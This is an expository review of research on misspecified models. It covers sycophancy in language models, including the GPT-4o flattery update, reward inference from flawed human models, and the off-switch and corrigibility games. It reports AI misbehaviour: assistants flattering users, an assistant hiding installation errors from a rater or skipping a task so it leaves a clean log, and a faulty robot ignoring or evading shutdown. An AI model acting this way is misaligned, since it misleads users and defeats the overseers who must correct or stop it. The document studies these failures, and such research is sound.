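The internal activity of language models also suggests that they do not represent agreement and accuracy on a single scale. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared a model's activity when it agreed with a correct claim and when it agreed with a false one despite having learned the correct answer. In the early layers, the directions that represented the two kinds of agreement were nearly identical. By layer 25 they were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.07. Adding the direction for false agreement to the model's activity increased false agreement and had little effect on correct agreement.

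These models can thus represent the distinction that the one-parameter assistant lacks, but they might not use it when predicting what people will approve of. The study did not measure this. The representations also differ between models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that giving in on facts and giving in on opinions had closely aligned representations in Gemma-3-12B but nearly unrelated ones in Llama-3.1-8B.

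### The simpler explanation

Assistants may flatter people because people reward them for it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens. In an idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), then rescales the results to sum to one. Here r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards.

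Suppose an assistant flatters 20% of the time before this training, and flattery scores one point more than honesty. Training with β = 1 raises the rate of flattery to 40%, and training with β = 3 raises it to about 83%. If honesty scored one point more instead, training with β = 1 would lower the rate to about 8%. In general, sycophancy on a question increases exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones, and this does not require the assistant to have any belief about what people like.

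The reward explanation predicts that flattery will decline when honesty earns more reward, whereas under the other explanation the one-parameter assistant may go on flattering.

Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of questions that contained a user's mistake. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the reward explanation predicts. But this procedure selects among answers without updating any belief, so it could not have revealed a trap.

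Even if raters generally prefer agreeing answers, the reward model may not learn to reward agreement. In the standard reward model, the difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first to the second. Suppose an agreeing answer beats each of nine honest answers 60% of the time but beats a tenth only 1% of the time. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet the honest answers have a higher average reward because the large difference in reward in the tenth comparison outweighs the small differences in the other nine.

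### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

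This supports the reward explanation. OpenAI gave users' approval more weight, and the model became more agreeable within a single update. But it does not rule out a trap, because OpenAI fixed the problem by restoring an earlier version. A better test would be to continue training the sycophantic version with the old rewards. If Xu and colleagues are right, it might keep flattering users.

OpenAI most clearly confused approval with quality in its own tests. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the company had no pre-release test that tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' reactions.

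### How much sycophancy comes from approval

Newer research suggests that neither explanation accounts for most of the sycophancy in some models. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Developers first train a model to predict text, then on examples of good responses, and then on preferences between answers. On three tests, the models showed at least 92% as much sycophancy before preference training as after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

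If a model is already sycophantic before it learns from approval, a mistaken model of approval cannot be the original cause, though it could still help preserve the behaviour. But the preference stage lowered sycophancy in several of the nine comparisons, so any such effect was too weak to prevent a decrease in those cases. Yang and colleagues also point out that many of the example responses were written by larger models that had already been through preference training. People's approval may therefore have had an earlier influence that the study could not detect.

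Sycophancy can also spread between models through training data that looks neutral. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on pairs of innocuous answers, in which a more sycophantic model wrote the preferred answer and a less sycophantic one wrote the rejected answer. The trained model became more sycophantic.

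People's preference for agreement is also weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human comparisons. People chose the more agreeable answer slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. In a separate test of 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, with no further training.

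Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that people may reward agreement with valid claims for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement itself is rewarded. This error is a form of omitted-variable bias, and it is a more plausible role for a wrong model than the one in *Epistemic Traps*. Suppose users are right 80% of the time, and raters approve of 90% of accurate answers and 30% of inaccurate ones, whether or not the answers agree with the user. Agreeing answers then win approval 78% of the time and disagreeing ones 42%. A reward model that could detect agreement but not accuracy would learn to reward agreement. When the user is wrong, it would still predict 78% approval for agreeing and 42% for disagreeing, although the true figures are 30% and 90%.

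In this example the raters have no bias towards agreement, and the reward model is the misspecified learner. Real reward models are more sensitive to accuracy. Those that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured correction over agreement on most questions. But when a reward model cannot distinguish accurate answers from inaccurate ones, it may reward agreement instead.

### Designing beliefs instead of rewards

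Xu and colleagues propose making AI systems safe by restricting what the systems can believe, an approach they call *Subjective Model Engineering*. They suggest building a separate risk-assessment module whose risk estimates cannot fall below a set minimum, training on more examples of failure and caution, and removing the parts of a network that represent dangerous beliefs. If a system could not believe that deception is safe enough to be worthwhile, it would never choose to deceive, whatever its experience.

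The guarantee depends on the payoffs. In the deception game, a minimum risk estimate of 50% is enough to prevent deception because the threshold is 45%. If the payoff from successful deception rises from 100 to 1,000, the threshold becomes 90%, and the same system deceives. A designer therefore has to know the largest reward that deception could bring, and still has to control rewards. The minimum also deliberately overstates some risks, so if it applied to harmless actions, the system would refuse many that are worth taking.

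Giving the assistant separate estimates of the approval that flattery and honesty earn would remove the trap but not end sycophancy, because an assistant that seeks approval would flatter wherever flattery earns more. Designers could instead prevent the assistant from believing that flattery earns more, but it would then be wrong wherever people do prefer flattery.

Nobody has yet found a part of a language model that corresponds to θ, but researchers can already reduce sycophancy by changing a model's internal activity. Baez and colleagues reduced opinion sycophancy in Llama to 7% by adjusting factual and opinion sycophancy separately, compared with 14% using one combined direction. This changes the model's behaviour but doesn't show what assumptions about approval it has learned. Choosing training data more carefully has better support, since Yang and colleagues found that most sycophancy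 was in place before preference training began.

Shapira and colleagues propose keeping RLHF but correcting the reward. They subtract a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false claim. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy, so it is one point in the example where flattery scores one point more than honesty. They proved that this method changes the outcome of ordinary RLHF less than any other way of preventing an increase, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. It requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false claims during training, and they have not tested it on a full training run. It also only keeps sycophancy at its level before preference training, which was already high in the models that Yang and colleagues studied.

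## Learning what a person wants from a wrong model of the person

In *reward inference*, a system observes a person's choices or ratings and tries to infer the goals that would explain them, so that it can pursue those goals where nobody has shown it what to do. When the data are actions, researchers usually call this *inverse reinforcement learning*.

Nobody can observe values directly, so an AI system has to assume how what people value relates to what they do. If that assumption leaves out an influence on people's choices, the system can predict those choices well and still be wrong about what people want.

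### The noisy-choice model

The usual assumption is that people tend to choose what they value most but sometimes make mistakes, especially between options of similar value. If V(a) is the value of option a, the probability of choosing it is

P(a) = e^(βV(a)) / Σ e^(βV(x)),

where the sum covers every available option x. The number β measures how consistent the person is. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best option. With two options the formula becomes

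P(a rather than b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(a) − V(b)))).

People who fit this formula are *Boltzmann-rational*. According to *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), Boltzmann rationality is the most common model of human feedback and underlies the standard reward model in RLHF.

Suppose a person values salad 1 more than cake, and β is 1. If they chose on values alone, they would pick salad 73% of the time. At the counter, temptation shifts their choice by 2 towards cake, so they choose as if cake were better by 1 and pick salad only 27% of the time.

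A learner whose model leaves out temptation infers that the difference in value is −1, which would produce a 27% chance of choosing salad, and concludes that the person prefers cake. More data make it more confident. If it starts with even odds between −1 and the true value of 1, the odds in favour of −1 are about 55 to 1 after 10 choices, 3 of them salad, and about 10²⁰ to 1 after 100 choices, 27 of them salad.

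The learner that believed in a 0.6 coin saw fewer heads than it expected, which was evidence that its model was wrong. This learner gets no such evidence, because its best-fitting model predicts salad 27% of the time and the person chooses it 27% of the time. It mistakes −1 for the person's preference, when −1 is the preference minus the temptation. The mistake does no harm if the learner only forecasts sales at the counter, but an assistant that ordered this person's lunch using this estimate would order cake every day.

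### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from biases

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show why trying to learn the temptation from the same data fails. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They suppose that the system already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

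Any reward function is still possible, because some planner would turn it into the observed behaviour. The person at the counter may value salad and give in to temptation, or value cake and choose a little carelessly. If the system assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, some reward function consistent with the data makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Some of the shortest programs give absurd explanations, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, or that the person values exactly the actions they take and so never makes a mistake. Either program is little longer than a description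 of the behaviour itself. A realistic account is longer because it has to spell out the person's biases, including details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour cannot even distinguish their goals from the opposite goals. If a planner and a reward function explain the behaviour, so do a planner that pursues the reverse of its goals and a reward function with every sign flipped, and this second description is barely longer than the first.

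The results about short programs assume a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that realistic accounts are longer. They conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions", which it cannot learn from behaviour. One such assumption would be that people's choices for tomorrow's lunch reflect their values better than their choices at the counter. People constantly make such assumptions about one another, and they often make the same ones.

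### Errors about options, knowledge and plans

A system can leave out many things besides temptation. Steinhardt and Evans point out in a 2017 essay that it may also be wrong about what the person was able to do. If the café had run out of salad, buying cake is no evidence of a preference for cake. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this error, which is catastrophic in some cases.

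A system may also be wrong about what the person knew. Suppose someone walks to a café that has already closed. If the system assumes they knew the opening hours, it may conclude that they wanted a walk.

In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to write a paper and waits until the last possible day. The work has a utility of −1 for her, and the system has to infer how much she values finishing. A rational person who cared would start at once, because waiting only delays the reward. After six days of waiting, a system that assumes her choices are rational apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to her valuing the finished paper less than the effort of writing it. A system that also allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate effort too much weight, never assigns this a high probability. When Alice finally does the work, the first system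 attributes all her behaviour to noise, and its estimate returns roughly to where it began.

Long plans also make it harder to learn what a person wants. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that models the person as enjoying boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. Another system that identifies the person's real goal, but mispredicts two days because of small errors elsewhere in its model, predicts only 98. A developer who keeps whichever system predicts better would keep the one that is wrong about the person's goal.

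### Which errors are tolerable

Every model of a person is wrong somewhere, so it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learner with the noisy-choice model still finds the best behaviour if, in every situation, the person's most frequent choice is the best one. For example, if temptation shifted the choice by only 0.5, the person would choose salad 62% of the time. The learner would infer a value of 0.5 instead of 1 but would still order salad. A temptation of 2 makes cake the most frequent choice, which breaks the condition.

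A learner can find the best option and still rank the others wrongly. Suppose salad is worth 1 to a person, a sandwich 0.5 and cake 0, and temptation adds 0.8 to cake. The person chooses salad most often, but the learner ranks cake above the sandwich, so it orders cake when the salad runs out. The learner is guaranteed to get the whole ranking right only if the person follows the noisy-choice formula exactly, although its value of β can be wrong. If the learner instead assumes that people always choose the best option, any departure from that assumption can mislead it.

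When goals take time to reach, the learner also needs a discount factor, which is the value of a reward in the next period relative to the same reward now. Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that any error in this number can make the learner wrong about the best behaviour. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that an error in the discount factor or in the learner's model of how actions change the world, however small, can make the inferred goals almost unrelated to the true ones. They had presumed in 2022 that a small error in the discount factor would leave the learner nearly right.

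Suppose an action brings a reward of 900 now and a penalty of 1,000 in the next period. With a discount factor of 0.9, this pair is worth 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so a learner that assumes 0.9 predicts that it will not affect behaviour. The learner therefore cannot rule out goals that contain such pairs. If the person's discount factor is actually 0.91, the pair is worth −10, which can outweigh everything else the person cares about.

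Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny change in behaviour can accompany a complete change in goals. With β at 1, a person who values salad 0.01 more than cake chooses salad 50.25% of the time, and one who values cake 0.01 more chooses salad 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the observed frequency therefore reverses the inferred preference. This mistake does the person little harm, since they hardly care which they get. Skalse and Abate's measure of distance between goals doesn't reflect how little is at stake, because it rescales all goals to the same size.

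### When a better model of people helps

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) start with a similar warning in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They measure the error in the model of the person by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real choices and the assumed ones. If actions are continuous, then for any data there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model, but whose inferred goals have a squared error of more than half the maximum.

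In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. The person generally prefers low numbers but cannot resist numbers in a tiny range just below 1. The range is so narrow that it barely affects their behaviour overall. But if the only recorded choice falls in that range, the learner infers a preference for high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the person's unusual behaviour has to occur exactly where the data are.

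They then give a condition that rules these cases out. Let θ* be the person's true goals, written as a list of numbers, and θ̃ the learner's estimate. Under the condition,

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is the average divergence between the real and assumed choices in the situations the person meets. The condition is that the logarithm of each choice's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards at a rate of at least c. Roughly, once an action has lost favour as θ rises, it must not regain it. This sounds natural, but Hong and colleagues found a simple exception on a three-by-three grid, where moving up is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

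In the salad example, the learner's error equals the temptation it leaves out, so a small omission causes only a small error. If the learner allowed for a temptation of 1.5 when the real one is 2, it would infer a value of 0.5 and order salad. Its original mistake is large because it ignores a large temptation.

Hong and colleagues' result also covers small errors in the discount factor, but it is compatible with what Skalse and Abate proved two years later because it assumes that only one set of goals fits the person's behaviour best. This excludes the cancelling rewards of 900 and 1,000. Skalse and Abate object that the assumption fails in most real cases, and that nobody has shown how often the curvature condition holds. The bound can also be too loose to help. With five actions and a largest reward of 3, it guarantees only that D is below 500 when a discount factor of 0.97 is mistaken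 for 0.98.

The experiments in the 2022 paper support its optimism within narrow limits. In one, ten people played a game about landing a spacecraft, and the learner had to infer where the landing pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers changed the learner's model of the player from a near-perfect pilot to one fitted to the real players, the error in the inferred location fell without sudden jumps. But the learner had only one number to infer, and the researchers had recordings of the people they were modelling.

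### Raters who see only part of the work

The same problem arises with ratings when a rater does not see everything the system did. Standard RLHF assumes that raters compare what actually happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see a partial record and rate what they believe happened. The paper keeps the noisy-choice formula but applies it to how good each outcome appears to the rater. With enough data, the system learns to maximise how good its work looks.

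Lang and colleagues define two resulting failures, in each case compared with the behaviour that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the system's work looks better to the rater and that the rater overestimates it by more on average.
- *Overjustification* means that the rater underestimates the work by less on average but the work is worth less, because the system spent too much on making a good impression.

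In their main example, an assistant installs graphics software called CUDA, and the user sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time, and a success is worth 10. A failure is worth −5 if the error is visible and −6 if it is hidden, because the user then finds out later. Leaving the computer alone is worth 0. When the log does not mention CUDA, the user thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, so such a log seems worth −0.6 to the user.

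| | True average value | Value as the user sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 2.0 | 4.7 |

Training favours hiding the errors. With these numbers, that would change only if a user who saw an empty log thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 83%.

Overjustification comes from too little trust. In this example, the assistant is asked to install NumPy, a programming library, and a successful installation normally leaves no message. A working copy is worth 10 to the user. The assistant can prove success with a long log, but reading the log subtracts 1. If the user thinks an empty log means success only half the time, a silent success looks worth 5 and a documented one 9, so the assistant learns to produce the long log. If the user instead puts the chance of success at 95%, an empty log looks worth 9.5, and the assistant does best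 by not installing NumPy at all, because that also leaves an empty log and cannot produce an error.

Lang and colleagues prove that when what happened fully determines the record, a system must show at least one of the two failures if this training leads it away from the best behaviour. The gap between how good its work looks and how good it is equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The system's work looks better than the best behaviour but is worse, so its gap is larger. That means the overestimate is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or the underestimate is lower, which is overjustification, or both.

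Telling the learner what the rater sees and believes removes this misspecification, but it may not reveal the rater's goals. In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors. The ratings therefore cannot show how the user values each kind of success, and a learner that knows exactly what the user sees and believes may still conclude that hiding errors is good. In the NumPy example, the ratings contain enough information. Lang and colleagues tested four settings of the two examples with simulated raters. Standard training failed in all four, while training that accounted for the rater's view found the best behaviour in three, one of them by luck.

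The learner may also have an incomplete view of the world. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a learner that misjudges the world's hidden state, and derives how this adds to the error that limited data already causes in its inferred rewards.

### When a system stops deferring

A system that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let that person switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Suppose the robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 1 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −1. Acting at once is worth 0.2 on average. If the person always judges the plan correctly, waiting is worth 0.6 on average, because the person stops the plan when it is bad.

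If the person decides wrongly in a share e of cases, waiting is worth 0.6 − e, so the robot should wait as long as e is below 40%. But if the robot is 95% sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 0.9 and waiting is worth 0.95 − e, so it waits only if it expects the person to err less than 5% of the time. The decision depends on the robot's beliefs about both the plan and the person, and either belief may be wrong. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of human error, and finds that five summary statistics determine the robot's choice.

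The salad learner shows how a system can fail to defer to a person. The learner is almost certain that the person prefers cake, and it expects them to choose salad by mistake 27% of the time. If the person asks for salad, the learner treats the request as one of those mistakes and brings cake.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and may disobey it. If the robot's model is correct and the person sometimes errs, the best robot disobeys some orders and serves the person better than one that always obeys. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

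A robot disobeys too often if its model lacks something the person cares about. Suppose a delivery robot weighs only time and fuel, and its owner orders it to take a slower, longer route that avoids a school. No weights on time and fuel make that route the best, so the robot never takes it. Irrelevant extra features make the robot obey more often than it should, because they give it more ways to make sense of an order. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend models with too many features over models with too few. They also found that if a robot picks the goals that make the person's orders most probable, being wrong about how rational the person is doesn't change its actions.

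*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines an error that extra features would not fix. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot values the −50 outcome at +54. A faulty robot prefers the risky action in both cases, so nothing it learns about the person changes its choice. This leads to a loss of 50 one time in 20, or 2.5 on average, which is more than the person can gain the rest of the time.

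If the person can order a shutdown before the harm occurs, the faulty robot ignores the order because it expects to gain by continuing. If programmers hard-wire the robot to obey, the person can order the safe action first and then a shutdown. A working robot earns 1 before it stops, and a faulty one starts on the risky action but stops at 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach the same result by a path where nobody can shut it down, it takes that path and causes the loss anyway.

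Rewarding the robot for shutting down does not solve this. If the reward is large, a working robot shuts itself down too. If the reward exactly replaces what the robot would have earned, the robot will still avoid the shutdown button for any slight gain. The earlier proofs that a robot's disobedience does no harm on average assume that the robot has correct beliefs about the person's goals, and a sign error breaks that assumption. Carey argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can check separately and that works even when the rest of the system is wrong. He leaves open how to build a learner with no reason to remove or avoid the module.

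### Richer models of people

The most direct remedy is to add the missing influence to the model. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports simulations in which wrongly assuming that choices were noisy harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. With a correct model, some biases even improved inference.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes letting β vary with the context, so that comparisons in which a bias is likely count for less. Suppose the salad learner has data on 100 choices made at the counter and 100 made the day before, when there is no temptation and the person chooses salad 73% of the time. If it uses a β of 1 throughout, the two sets cancel out and it infers a value of 0. If it uses a β of 0.1 for the choices at the counter, it infers about 0.87, close to the true value of 1. But this method requires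 a way to identify which choices are likely to be biased, and it also requires some reliable choices. With only the choices at the counter, no positive β would give the inferred value the right sign.

People also learn, so their early choices may not reflect their later ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person whose average regret goes to zero. In general, such a person's behaviour reveals only which action they prefer in each situation, not how they rank the others. Stronger guarantees require stronger assumptions about the person, such as noisy choice. A person who is still learning cannot fit that assumption exactly, because the formula requires them to know the value of every option.

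### Wider uncertainty and better questions

A learner whose model includes temptation still cannot determine its size from the choices at the counter, which show only that value minus temptation is −1. Suppose the learner starts with the same belief about value and temptation, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After unlimited data from the counter, its estimate of the value is −0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.71. It still infers that the person probably prefers cake, but it assigns a 24% probability to salad, where the original learner assigned almost none.

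That remaining doubt gives it a reason to defer or to ask. Armstrong and Mindermann also recommend staying nearly agnostic in some settings, because a wrong model can lead to disastrous decisions with high confidence. But a learner cannot act usefully if it considers every possible goal, so it has to consider fewer and may leave out the one that matters. Carey points out that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so designers must use approximations, any of which may contain an error.

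*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) is about active preference learning, in which the system chooses what to ask. Whether an answer helps depends on the conditions under which the person gives it. Asking "salad or cake?" at the counter still produces the same biased answers, while asking the day before avoids the temptation. The original learner would assign almost no value to either question, because it judges questions by its own model, which already predicts the answer with near certainty.

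Raters could also question the system, which Lang and colleagues suggest along with paying for some ratings based on the full record. If the user could ask the assistant whether the CUDA installation had failed, the missing log entry would matter less. The user would still need a way to extract the system's knowledge in terms a person can understand, which Lang and colleagues described in 2024 as an unsolved problem. If raters couldn't check the assistant's answers, training could reward it for reporting success.

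## Whether the learner or an outsider can discover the error

The learner that takes a fair coin for a 0.6 coin and the one that watches someone choose at the café counter cannot find their mistakes by updating their beliefs, because both model classes leave out the truth. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) write in *Which misspecifications persist?* that the standard Bayesian theory therefore predicts that every misspecification lasts forever. Esponda and Pouzo acknowledge that most of the theory so far describes learners that never suspect that their model is wrong.

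Finding the error requires checking whether the best candidate model fits the data well enough, not only whether it fits better than the others. In the coin example, counting heads is enough. The error is harder to find when the wrong model fits the data, as it does for two oblivious sellers that have settled at the joint-monopoly price and sell exactly what their demand lines predict.

A learner can also mistake a poor fit for noise. Suppose a seller's sales vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.1, and its rival's price varies independently with the same standard deviation. In the example market, where a = b = 1 and c = 0.5, the rival's price changes raise the standard deviation of sales at a given price to about 0.112. A seller that estimates the noise from its own records will put it at 0.112 and have no other figure to compare this with.

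### Patterns in the forecast errors

A *residual* is the difference between an outcome and its forecast. If a model is right, its residuals are unrelated to any information the learner had when it made the forecast, so a pattern in them means the model leaves something out.

The simplest check is to group the residuals by action. Suppose the assistant that uses one number for two approval rates answers honestly in one conversation out of ten. Its θ of 0.56 implies that users will approve of 44% of its honest answers, but they approve of 80%. Over 1,000 conversations, 100 of them with honest answers, that gap is about seven standard deviations. The check needs some record of each action, so it can't be used on an assistant that always flatters.

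To detect its error, a seller that ignores its rival has to compare its residuals with something outside its model. Least squares makes the residuals uncorrelated with the seller's own price, however biased the slope is, so plotting them against that price shows no linear trend. Plotting them against the rival's price is more useful. Here are the three periods that led seller 1 to fit the line 1.2 − 0.75p and settle on a price of 0.8.

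| Own price | Rival's price | Sales | Forecast | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.525 | +0.025 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.6 | −0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.675 | +0.025 |

A regression on seller 1's own prices would predict rival prices of 0.85, 0.8 and 0.75. The actual prices were 0.05 higher, 0.1 lower and 0.05 higher. Each residual is exactly half the corresponding difference, and one half is the true value of c, the effect of the rival's price on seller 1's sales.

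The check fails where the bias is largest. If the two sellers had charged the same prices in the same order, the line 1 − 0.5p would have passed through every point and the residuals would all be zero. A record of the rival's prices would not help, because it would be identical to the seller's own.

Noise makes the error slower to detect. With the standard deviations of 0.1 above, a seller needs about 40 periods for an 80% chance of detecting the link between its residuals and the rival's price at the 5% significance level. If the noise in sales were ten times as large, it would need about 3,100 periods.

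If the seller can't see the rival's prices, it can only look for patterns in its sales over time. If the rival keeps each price for a month, sales will stay above the forecast for weeks and then below it, although a change of season could have the same effect. If the rival picks a new price at random every day, sales won't show this pattern.

The café learner's model reproduces the choices at the counter, so there are no residuals to reveal its error. To detect it, the learner would need choices from another setting, such as orders the person placed a day ahead. It would predict salad for 27% of those orders, but the person would choose it for 73%.

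### Random tests of one's own actions

A seller can detect a missing influence without knowing what it is. It adds a small random amount to each price and estimates the slope of demand from those changes alone, as Nambiar and colleagues' seller does. It then compares this slope with the one estimated from its past record. In the example market, two sellers at a price of 1 have records that give a slope of −0.5, while random tests by one of them give −1. If that seller randomly raises or lowers its price by 0.1 in each of 100 periods, and the noise in sales is again 0.1, the standard error of the new slope is 0.1, so the two estimates are five standard errors apart.

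Economists call a model over-identified when the data offer more ways to estimate it than it needs. If the model is right, every way should give the same answer apart from chance, and Hansen's J-statistic is a standard measure of the disagreement. In *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025) reviewed recent *American Economic Review* papers that use a common estimation method for such models and found little formal testing. They regard misspecification as normal and point out that when a model is wrong, different estimators measure different things. For example, an estimate from the seller's past record measures the effect of both sellers changing their prices together, while an estimate from its random tests measures the effect of changing its own price alone.

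The comparison fails if the rival's random changes are correlated with the seller's own. When they always match, the tests also give −0.5, so the two estimates are the same even though both are wrong. Tests can also be too small to reveal the error. The airline, for example, sees no high-fare sales unless it holds back more than 10 seats.

Ordinary variation in what people want can replace deliberate tests. Fudenberg and Lanzani describe a buyer who bids for an object that is worth 1, 2 or 3 to its seller, with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, and 3.1 more than that to the buyer. The seller's asking price is what the object is worth to them. If the bid is at least that high, the seller accepts it and the buyer pays the bid. The buyer wrongly believes that the asking price is unrelated to the object's value.

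A buyer who always bids 2 gets only objects worth 1 or 2 to their sellers, averaging 1.75. The buyer therefore expects to gain 1.9 from a bid of 2 and 1.85 from a bid of 3, and keeps bidding 2. In fact, a bid of 3 would gain about 2.27, because it would also attract the best objects. Allowing for a link between price and value does not help this buyer, who has never seen an object from a seller asking 3. If the buyer's own need for the object varied, they would sometimes bid 3 and get evidence of the error. Fudenberg and Lanzani therefore expect this error to be less common where tastes differ.

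### Comparison with a wider model

The usual remedy for a misspecified model is to widen it. Armstrong (2025) reviews the statistical literature on drawing valid conclusions from wrong models and finds that much of it expands the model until one can defend it as correct. For an oblivious seller, the obvious step is to add the rival's price to the model. The seller then needs a record of the rival's price, which must have varied separately from the seller's own.

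A wider model always fits past data at least as well as a narrower one that it contains, so a better fit proves little. Suppose a learner has the correct model of a fair coin and compares it with one that can choose any probability of heads after seeing the flips. After any given large number of flips, there is about a 1.4% chance that the flexible model makes the data look at least 20 times as likely. A learner that keeps checking will almost surely see this eventually. Ba's *Online Appendix for “Robust Misspecified Models”* (2025) proves more generally that if an agent compares models by their best fit in hindsight, a flexible enough alternative can displace any model, even a correct one.

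The learner can avoid this by testing both models on data it did not use to fit either one. But new data from the same resting point have the same gaps as the old. If both sellers keep charging 1, the false line will fit new sales as well as it fit the old ones.

### Which wrong models survive

A better fit does not make a new model spread if its users make worse decisions. Fudenberg and Lanzani study this in a population where each generation fits its models to the previous generation's data. Models whose users earn more become more common. When a few people start using a wider model, it may spread or die out.

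In Nyarko's monopolist example, the effect of widening the model depends greatly on where it is widened. Suppose that in a population of such sellers, one in 36 charges the high price of 10 and the rest charge 2. They all consider demand intercepts up to 40 and slopes up to 3.5, but the true values are 42 and 4. A few sellers then begin to consider intercepts up to 40.3. Their best-fitting demand line has an intercept of 40.3 and a slope of about 3.43, which clearly favours the low price. These sellers earn 68 on average, compared with 66.7 for the others, so their model spreads.

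In Fudenberg and Lanzani's version, nobody considers slopes above 10/3. The sellers with the wider model again raise the intercept to 40.3 but cannot raise the slope. Their line predicts a revenue of 69.7 at the high price of 10 and 67.3 at the low price, so they charge 10, earn 20 and disappear, although their model fits the data better and is closer to the truth. Fudenberg and Lanzani find that when the model is extended slightly in every direction, the old model survives if at least about 97% of sellers charge the low price. If fewer do, the data contain more evidence of how sharply sales fall, and the wider model leads to the better price.

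Fudenberg and Lanzani also prove that a self-confirming equilibrium survives every such extension, provided nobody has to experiment, because the existing model already predicts perfectly what its users see. If an airline holds back no seats and, as it expects, makes no high-fare sales, it would learn nothing from its latest flights even with a better model. Its early flights would reveal the error, but people in their model use only the last generation's data.

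An error can also survive because it combines two wrong assumptions that must be corrected together. In its refined form, Ptolemaic astronomy held that the Sun goes round the Earth and that the stars and planets go round both. Fudenberg and Lanzani note that dropping either assumption alone did not improve the theory, which may help explain why it lasted over a thousand years.

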